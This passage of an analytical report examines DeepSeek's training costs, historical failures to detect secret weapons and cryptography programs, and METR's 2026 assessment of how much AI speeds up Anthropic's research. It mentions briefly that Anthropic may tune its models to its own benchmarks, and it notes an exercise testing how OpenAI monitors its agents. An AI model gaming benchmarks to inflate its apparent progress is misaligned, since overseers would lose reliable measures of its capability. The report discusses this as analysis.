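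If the estimate is right, the V3 run used about 4% of the chips. DeepSeek could have repeated the run every 12 days on the 10,000 H800s alone, so it had plenty of compute for experiments.

The estimate is uncertain. High-Flyer shares the chips and uses some for trading, so not all of the $1.6 billion went to AI research. Patel and colleagues were confident only that DeepSeek's hardware spending was well above $500 million, which is less than a third of their central figure. They did not publish their evidence for each type of chip, and referred readers to a separate industry model for details. Amodei used the same estimate but warned that it might not be true. In interviews he had misstated it as 50,000 H100s, which he later corrected.

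Patel and colleagues also noted that the January version of the R1 paper didn't mention compute, and argued that the true amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. The September figures don't support this. Training R1-Zero and R1 took 512 H800s a total of less than 12 days. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered these chips before export restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek did leave out the cost of preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which it used older A100 chips.

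In January, before DeepSeek released the figures, Epoch AI estimated from public details that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, more than three times the true amount. DeepSeek hadn't published how many answers the model generated during this training, so Epoch AI took the numbers from one of the company's earlier papers and warned that they were its biggest source of uncertainty. For R1-Zero, this gave almost 100 times as many answers as DeepSeek used, but each answer took about 20 times as much chip time as Epoch AI had assumed. These errors mostly canceled out, so the cost estimate for that stage was only five times too high.

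### A breakthrough, a trend or a copy

Even people who understood the cost figures disagreed about how DeepSeek had done so well. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) attributes its success to a breakthrough by Chinese engineers, whom export controls had pushed to use limited computing power more efficiently. Some technical details fit this explanation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized parts, and those parts sit on different chips. Data moves between H800s less than half as fast as between H100s. DeepSeek wrote software that did calculations while the data was moving, and placed parts that often work together close to each other.

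Multi-head latent attention and mixture-of-experts designs save money for any developer, with or without export controls. Amodei granted that DeepSeek's engineering was impressive but thought the company was not much shorter of chips than American developers, so scarcity wasn't the main reason for its innovations.

Amodei attributed V3's low cost to training costs falling about as fast as usual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by then cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than the American models, measured in compute. Normal progress would therefore have made V3 about eight times cheaper to train than those models, and he thought it was "on-trend at best".

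Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls, so his assumptions need checking. Suppose Sonnet cost $30 million. An eightfold reduction gives $3.75 million, so V3, at $5.6 million, was somewhat more expensive than the trend implies. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the expected cost rises to between $7.5 million and $10 million, and V3 was somewhat cheaper than that. If costs were falling sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated for algorithmic efficiency, an equally good model would cost $5 million to $8 million, and V3 was on trend. Under all three sets of assumptions, V3's cost was within a factor of two of what an observer should have expected.

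The comparison with Altman's $100 million also looks less dramatic given the dates. If he meant GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, then at a fourfold cost reduction each year, a model of the same quality would have cost about $4 million by December 2024.

R1 itself was cheap because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Amodei wrote that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was still enough for huge gains. Several companies with a good base model could therefore catch up with o1 at the same time. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, which supports this explanation.

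Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models. In January, the media reported that OpenAI researchers believed this, and Patel and colleagues thought some of the data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose.

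R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy o1's reasoning. Its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in the required format and used no worked examples. During training, its score on a high school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected the full text through ordinary use. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't rule out copying but said other groups' replications suggested that DeepSeek's method worked without it. The evidence is weaker for V3, because DeepSeek hasn't published the training data and nobody has measured how much the answers on those web pages helped.

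### What DeepSeek did next

If R1 had been a unique breakthrough, DeepSeek should have caught up with American developers or overtaken them. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing center, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated a lag of about eight months (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). The estimates use different methods, so they don't show that DeepSeek had fallen further behind, but they give no sign that it was closing the gap.

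On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 fell furthest behind on tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. It nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public set of science questions (90% to 91%) but trailed it on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (44% to 60%).

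CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the commerce secretary used CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek to announce that American AI "dominates". But CAISI chose its tests before seeing V4's results, and DeepSeek agrees with part of CAISI's conclusion. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company claimed to match GPT-5.4 in programming contests but conceded that open models, including its own, still lagged behind closed ones as coding agents.

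DeepSeek's price advantage also turned out to be modest. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. These are costs to users, not training costs, but they are far from R1's 27-fold price advantage over o1.

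DeepSeek has kept releasing models steadily. DeepSeek (2025) lists a preview of V4 in April 2026, the finished V4-Pro in August, and two versions of the smaller V4.1-Flash in September and October. It has also needed far more money than the V3 figure led people to expect. In November 2026, TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported that the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion, in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL. That would pay for more than 2,500 training runs like V3's.

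Later evidence therefore fits Amodei's explanation best. DeepSeek's engineers made real advances, and copied text may have helped V3 a little, but the result was close to the existing trend. Investors also misjudged how cheaper training would affect demand for chips. Amodei had argued that companies would spend the savings on better models, and spending on AI chips has since kept growing quickly.

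### Published methods and human researchers

DeepSeek is an easy case for outsiders because it published so much. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the Nature referees, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand". The January crash happened mainly because investors overlooked published evidence and misunderstood what the cost figure covered. Some information was unavailable, though. Outsiders had to wait eight months for the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, and they still don't know how much DeepSeek spent on experiments. A closed developer could have made the same advances without publishing V2's design or V3's chip-hours, leaving outsiders with little evidence beyond R1's scores and price.

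The episode was also not a case of AI research automation, because DeepSeek's employees, about 150 people by Patel and colleagues' estimate, developed the methods. Its models did some supporting work. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote tests for programming problems, while V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning to make it readable and judged whether some answers were correct. People chose the problems, the rewards and the training method for R1-Zero, although DeepSeek describes its training as "self-evolution". If AI systems had invented V3's design, V3's report could have contained the same table of chip-hours, and even its most careful readers might not have noticed.

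## Earlier attempts to detect secret technology programs

Many outsiders misjudged DeepSeek even though it published most of its methods. Governments have often had to track rivals that published nothing, and in several of these cases historians can now compare what outsiders believed with what was happening.

### Missing papers and the first bomb projects

In 1939 and early 1940, physics journals published many papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. According to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that physicists in Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on fission for two years. He concluded that the Germans and the Western Allies must both be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program.

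Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States. Germany was also doing secret uranium research, but by the end of 1942 it had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The missing papers suggested that governments thought fission was worth hiding, but did not indicate how far each country had got.

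Spies did better, getting Soviet intelligence the text of a British report on the military use of atomic energy by October 1941 (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013, *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*). One of Flyorov's letters reached the official in charge of science, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Work on a Soviet bomb began in earnest only in the spring of 1943, about 18 months after the spies supplied the report.

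The Allies meanwhile worried about Germany. German scientists had been the first to split uranium, and many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead. HistoryNet recounts that Germany had quickly rebuilt a damaged heavy-water plant in Norway. The only use anyone could think of for so much heavy water was a nuclear chain reaction, according to The New York Review of Books. German scientists did want it for reactor experiments, but those experiments were far from producing a bomb.

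In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe, captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon. The Germans had given up on building one almost two years earlier.

German physicists made the opposite mistake. Ten of them were prisoners in England when they heard about Hiroshima. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* quotes their secretly recorded reactions. Werner Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, and Otto Hahn doubted that the Americans could have run a reactor long enough to make bomb material. The Americans had built enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State and employed more than 100,000 people.

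### A Soviet bomb four years early

After World War II, American analysts tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts. In October 1946, they expected it between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. They repeated these dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr) reports that they repeated the 1953 date about three weeks after the test.

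The analysts had started with a measurable quantity, uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain were buying up supplies elsewhere. The analysts didn't know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts had evidence that the Soviet nuclear program was larger than they thought. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and there was no non-nuclear use for so much of it. Shipping records later showed three rail cars of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but rejected the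 figure because it didn't fit their estimate of the Soviet ore supply.

Steury thinks the analysts, many of them physicists and engineers, may have trusted geological data more than reports from secret sources. They had also heard that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947, according to the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. This was weak evidence that the program was slow, because an impatient leader may be unhappy with the pace of even a fast program.

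Their worst-case calculation was much more accurate than their main forecast. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after starting theirs, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. American experience was a good guide to the pace, but the analysts set the starting date about six months too late and treated January 1950 as barely possible.

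The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 within weeks, from radioactive debris carried by wind out of the country. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, explains that the detection system was ready only just in time. The Soviets had announced nothing when President Truman revealed the test on September 23, so it might have stayed secret without the system.

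The same system couldn't detect research. According to Holloway, the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before its first test in August 1953. In 1950, American supporters of a hydrogen bomb had argued that the Soviets might be ahead on the hydrogen bomb too, because they had tested an atomic bomb so early.

Soviet leaders knew more about the American program, but the information wasn't always useful. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed them early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists kept working on one of these ideas until early 1954, although it never led to a practical weapon. The Americans had found a better design in 1951.

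### Weapons that weren't there

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. US intelligence agencies began forecasting how many missiles the Soviets would soon have ready to fire at the United States. The first two forecasts in the table come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the third from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and the last from the department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

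| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 launchers, depending on the agency | Mid-1963 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Already in place |
| September 1961 | 75–125 launchers | Mid-1963 |

During the 1960 election campaign, the American press said the Soviets had hundreds of ICBM launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. Even the September 1961 estimate of launchers in place was too high. By October 1963, analysts believed that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site, according to the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The missile worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and around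 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to wait for a better one.

American agencies knew a lot about the missile's tests from tracking them by radar and radio, but almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. So they reasoned from what the Soviets could build and would probably want. Khrushchev encouraged them by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

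In August 1960 the agencies couldn't positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief thought this was evidence of a small force. Most of the others disagreed, because they couldn't watch the vast areas where missiles might be. They had a point, because failing to find something is good evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it.

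Satellites soon made such a search possible. The first successful mission of the Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. By September 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. That spring, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

The new evidence also improved the forecasts. In October 1963, analysts counted 105 to 120 operational launchers, within the range they had forecast two years earlier. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, had continued to forecast about 250.

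US agencies made a similar mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. United Nations inspectors had left in 1998, so the agencies had little recent evidence from inside the country. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, and Western agencies had underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts thought aluminum rocket tubes were parts for enriching uranium, and believed an Iraqi defector's invented story about mobile germ-weapon factories. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

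### Secrets that lasted for decades

*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (FAS) describes how the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 while massively expanding its own program. From the mid-1970s, Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian research, did much of the work. Alibek, its former deputy chief, writes in *Biohazard* that it had more than forty sites. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) reports that it employed several thousand scientists and technicians.

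A 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk gave Western governments some warning of the Soviet biological weapons program. The CIA blamed weapons research there, according to The Spectator (1993). The Kremlin denied it. The program's true size became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, and the public learned of it even later. The British shared what he told them with the United States, but the National Security Archive notes that President Bush didn't raise it with Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit that December.

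The British intelligence agency GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for even longer. With older codes, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key needed to read it. James Ellis of GCHQ suggested in 1970 that this was possible, and by 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks had found a practical method. GCHQ disclosed the work only in 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

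By then the secret had long stopped giving GCHQ an advantage. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea in 1976 without knowing about the British work, and other academics soon found the same method as Cocks. But their success gave them no reason to suspect that GCHQ had made the same discoveries earlier. Governments were also slow to use the invention, so outsiders had little to notice. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the first military device to use it dates from the 1980s.

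### Do large plants give a program away?

Outsiders might discover programs with large plants sooner than programs made of ideas and small laboratories. The table compares the cases. The delay is the time between the secret fact and outsiders' first good evidence of it. The numbers of people are rough because many workers on secret projects never learn what the project is for.

| Case | Physical footprint | People who knew | Main source | Delay | Direction of error |
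|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western bomb effort, seen from Moscow | Small in 1941, then huge | Few in 1941 | Spies | Under a year | Broadly correct |
| US bomb, seen from Germany | Huge | Over 100,000 workers, most unaware of the purpose | News of Hiroshima | About 3 years | Too low |
| German bomb effort | Laboratories, heavy water | A small group of scientists | Captured papers | About 2 years | Too high |
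| Soviet atomic bomb | Mines, reactors, factories | Thousands, few with the whole picture | Fallout | Weeks after the test | Too low |
| Soviet ICBMs | Four launchers and a test range | Senior officials, missile crews | Satellites, an informant | About 3 years | Too high |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 40 sites | Thousands | A defector | About 15 years | Too low |
| Public-key cryptography | None | A few specialists | GCHQ's own disclosure | 24 years | Too low |
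| Iraqi weapons | Little after 1991 | A small circle of leaders | Search after invasion | About 13 years | Too high |

The two extreme cases fit the expectation that programs with fewer physical traces stay secret longer. Public-key cryptography needed no buildings and stayed secret longest, while the Soviet atomic bomb test was impossible to contain and became known within weeks. The hydrogen bomb is also good evidence, because it involved the same two countries and the same Soviet secrecy as the atomic bomb, and American detectors picked up the explosions but not the research behind them.

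A large plant makes discovery quicker only if outsiders can observe it and can rule out an innocent purpose. German physicists had no way of seeing the enormous American plants, so the size of those plants didn't help them. Biopreparat had far more buildings than the German bomb effort, but this didn't make discovery quicker, because a laboratory for germ weapons can look like one for vaccines. It is much easier to rule out an innocent purpose for an ICBM launch site than for a pharmaceutical factory.

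Eight cases can't establish a general rule, especially since they exclude any program that is still secret. Programs that mainly produced ideas are probably the most underrepresented, because they leave the least evidence for historians.

Outsiders tended to overestimate secret programs when they knew a rival had the ability and motive but couldn't check what it had done, as with German nuclear research and Soviet missiles. They tended to underestimate programs when they had an apparently good reason to think them impossible or harmless, such as a shortage of uranium or a civilian cover story. A previous surprise could also push the next estimate too far the other way. The Soviet atomic bomb came earlier than expected, which made it easier to believe in a large Soviet missile force, and Iraq's hidden nuclear work before 1991 made the 2002 claims about its weapons more plausible.

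People inside a secret program were often the best sources on it, and Pasechnik exposed a real one. But the Iraqi defector described a program that didn't exist, so outsiders still had to check what such sources said.

### How far AI developers resemble these programs

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that checking compliance with AI agreements will raise problems similar to those in nuclear arms control. In both fields, inspectors have to cover companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, and count equipment that also has peaceful uses. The report suggests that governments are less willing to accept costly checks on AI because they have treated its security risks as a lower priority, but that this could change.

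*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, but the paper argues that AI has nothing equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Research on what goes on inside neural networks hasn't yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

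The distinction also applies to research speed. Inspectors could count a developer's chips much as they count missiles, but a better training method leaves no physical trace comparable to the fallout from a nuclear test. Data centers are hard to interpret for the same reason Biopreparat's laboratories were, because the same building can serve customers or run automated research. The calcium shipments show that even a good physical measurement is useless if analysts reject it for contradicting what they already believe.

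Outsiders who judge the speed of AI research from benchmarks take the same risk as the missile forecasters, because test results don't show how widely developers use a model. They could easily assume that a model capable of automating a task already does so throughout the company, or that nothing has changed because no one outside has seen a change.

AI developers are more open than these secret programs in some ways. GCHQ never needed to sell its invention, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers, who can test a new model as soon as it goes on sale. Biopreparat's scientists couldn't resign and join an American laboratory, while AI researchers regularly move to rival companies. Confidentiality agreements limit what these researchers can say, but they still know which approaches worked. Rivals learn more from these moves than the public does, though, and customers can test how good a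 model is but not how quickly the company made it.

The biggest difference between these earlier cases and AI development is speed. The Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and the information was still useful although it was almost two years late. A similar delay would make most information about an AI developer obsolete. On Anthropic's capability index, the company's best public model in December 2026 scored about 37 points above o1, OpenAI's best public reasoning model two years earlier.

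## What an evaluator found inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine how fast its models were improving and how much AI was contributing. As a result, outsiders learned about the company's research in 2026 much sooner than governments usually learned about their rivals' secret programs. METR's assessment, published on November 5, is the best available check on what others had inferred from public evidence.

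### What METR examined

Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the company's analyses of its AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

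*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR never used the unreleased models and didn't ask to, so it had to rely on Anthropic's test scores. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capability and safety work.

Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized a company's redactions.

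### How much faster the models improve

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. A technical explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the index as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR fitted one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the later ones, and the second was 1.9 times as steep. So Anthropic's models had made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

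METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't establish a doubling. The table adds estimates by Anthropic and by the LessWrong user dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways.

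| Analysis | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, in the system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and faster growth after it | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same jump, with faster growth starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the others' scores are a poor standard for judging Anthropic.

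### The trend with and without internal models

According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models to the chart raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. The addition also made it much harder to believe that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos.

METR's newer trend is about 29 points a year, so the older one was about 15. If Mythos had been only a one-time jump and growth had then returned to the older rate, the models available to Anthropic's staff should have gained about 4 points between August and November. They gained 10.5, according to scores Anthropic published in December. Each score is uncertain by a few points, but the difference is large.

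There may still have been a jump. Dprkay finds it hard to explain otherwise why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out later. A jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the chart quite well. Dprkay also expects a delay between when staff get a better model and when its help shows up in new models, because researchers have to learn to use it and training takes time. On that view, Anthropic's pace may have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and have doubled only recently.

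People disagree about whether the internal models were needed to see the acceleration. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the acceleration shows only when those models are included. But the late-2025 change that nostalgebraist pointed out in Epoch's public scores implies a speedup of about 1.7x. An outsider could therefore have estimated the size of the speedup fairly well, but would have had trouble showing what caused it or that it would last.

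Even with its inside view, METR published its finding more than a year after the faster trend began around October 2025. The 12 weeks between the start of its work and publication brought about as much progress as five and a half months at the old pace. By the end of November, Anthropic's staff also had a stronger model than any on METR's chart.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the speedup, perhaps about 80%. METR called this a subjective judgment with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

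One researcher told METR that implementing an idea had once taken a day or two, so some experiments never seemed worth the effort, but that with AI, staff tried far more ideas. In October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, so the speedup came mainly from AI helping people. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make such contributions on its own.

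If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's central estimate is far above that forecast, but the low end of its range is not. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at 1.24, within Greenblatt's forecast.

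The staff's own estimates were much higher. In October, staff used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls to rate how much the best internal model sped up their work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR considered this very loose evidence. It had already given little weight to one of Anthropic's more formal surveys, and an emoji poll is easy to answer without thinking about what "faster" means. The people who benefit most from AI may also be more likely to vote. The question was also about individual work, not how fast the company's models improve.

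A large labor speedup is still compatible with a doubling of progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, if compute for experiments is unchanged, AI would need to make staff about 4.2 times as fast to speed up progress by a factor of 1.8. Redwood Research had considered about that large a labor speedup very unlikely in April, when the models were weaker. The required labor speedup falls to about 3 with the higher exponent on labor and rises to about 14 with the lower one. The polls are therefore believable if research depends heavily on compute.

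*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar calculation. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and saw only the public version. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires finding better methods 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and compute matter about equally for finding them, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold after months at the higher pace.

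Cotra noted that the result was surprisingly close to the staff's 12, but warned that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The calculation also starts by assuming that AI has roughly doubled progress, so the agreement shows that the polls could be right if METR is right, but doesn't confirm either.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had already publicly answered the same question in its August 2026 risk report, which described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains.

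METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

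The public wording was accurate but easy to misunderstand. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97, and those who already agreed with Greenblatt's forecast had no reason to change their minds. The sentence also compared the speed of the work with what it would have been without AI. By METR's central estimates for October, that ratio was about 1.8, so the sentence might have been true even then.

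The number 2 mattered because it is part of the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. In its separate review of the risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

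In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought the company had already met it. The public had heard "not yet" in August and "imminently" in the filing, without any measurement that readers could check.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. Although METR was free to share its main conclusions, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

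METR had secured the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. dprkay quotes one researcher's remark from the assessment, which begins "My favored interpretation:" and continues with a note that Anthropic had redacted a factor other than AI. Readers can tell that someone inside the company had a rival explanation for the speedup, but not what it was.

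Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

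The company's reason is convincing for a description of a training method, which a rival could copy. It is less convincing for a growth rate alone, since knowing that Anthropic's methods had become more efficient twice as quickly would not show anyone how to do the same, though it might persuade competitors to spend more on the same kind of research. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted passages contained descriptions of methods or only growth rates.

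The redactions don't seem to have stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic, because it published a less reassuring view of the threshold than the company's own. But the public version omits, among other things, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speedup, so the public can examine the evidence for the faster pace much better than the evidence for its cause. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want to see the full version.

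### Other explanations for the trend

METR warned that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's models would normally have gained 18 points a year in that period, but a few disappointing releases held them to 15, the new rate of 29 would be about 1.6 times the normal one. The choice of baseline also matters for the safety policy, because Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may be higher than METR's baseline.

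METR's account partly fits nostalgebraist's preferred explanation, a late gain from reinforcement learning, because METR also thinks causes other than AI were important at first. They disagree about what was keeping the pace high in October 2026, and the public can't see METR's evidence on that.

Hiring is another possible explanation for the speedup. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it as a leading cause. But Anthropic was already hiring quickly during the slower period, and growing staff at a constant rate would do more to maintain the old pace than to raise it. Hiring could explain the speedup more easily if the research teams had grown much faster than the rest of the company, or if Anthropic had recruited unusually good people. METR saw the internal headcount figures and still credited most of the speedup to AI.

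Benchmark tuning could make the speedup look larger than it is. Anthropic may train its models with its own benchmarks in mind, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested for Mythos Preview. A constant amount of tuning would raise all the scores without changing the slope, so tuning could explain the speedup only if Anthropic has tuned its models more and more heavily since late 2025. Even if the gains are real, they may be smaller on open-ended work, where results are harder to grade.

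METR's result also applies to only one company. No outside group has published a comparable measurement of research speed at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI in 2026, but that exercise tested how well OpenAI monitors its agents. Anthropic may be a poor guide to the other two companies, since it might have used AI better than they did or been catching up.

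### How forecasters reacted

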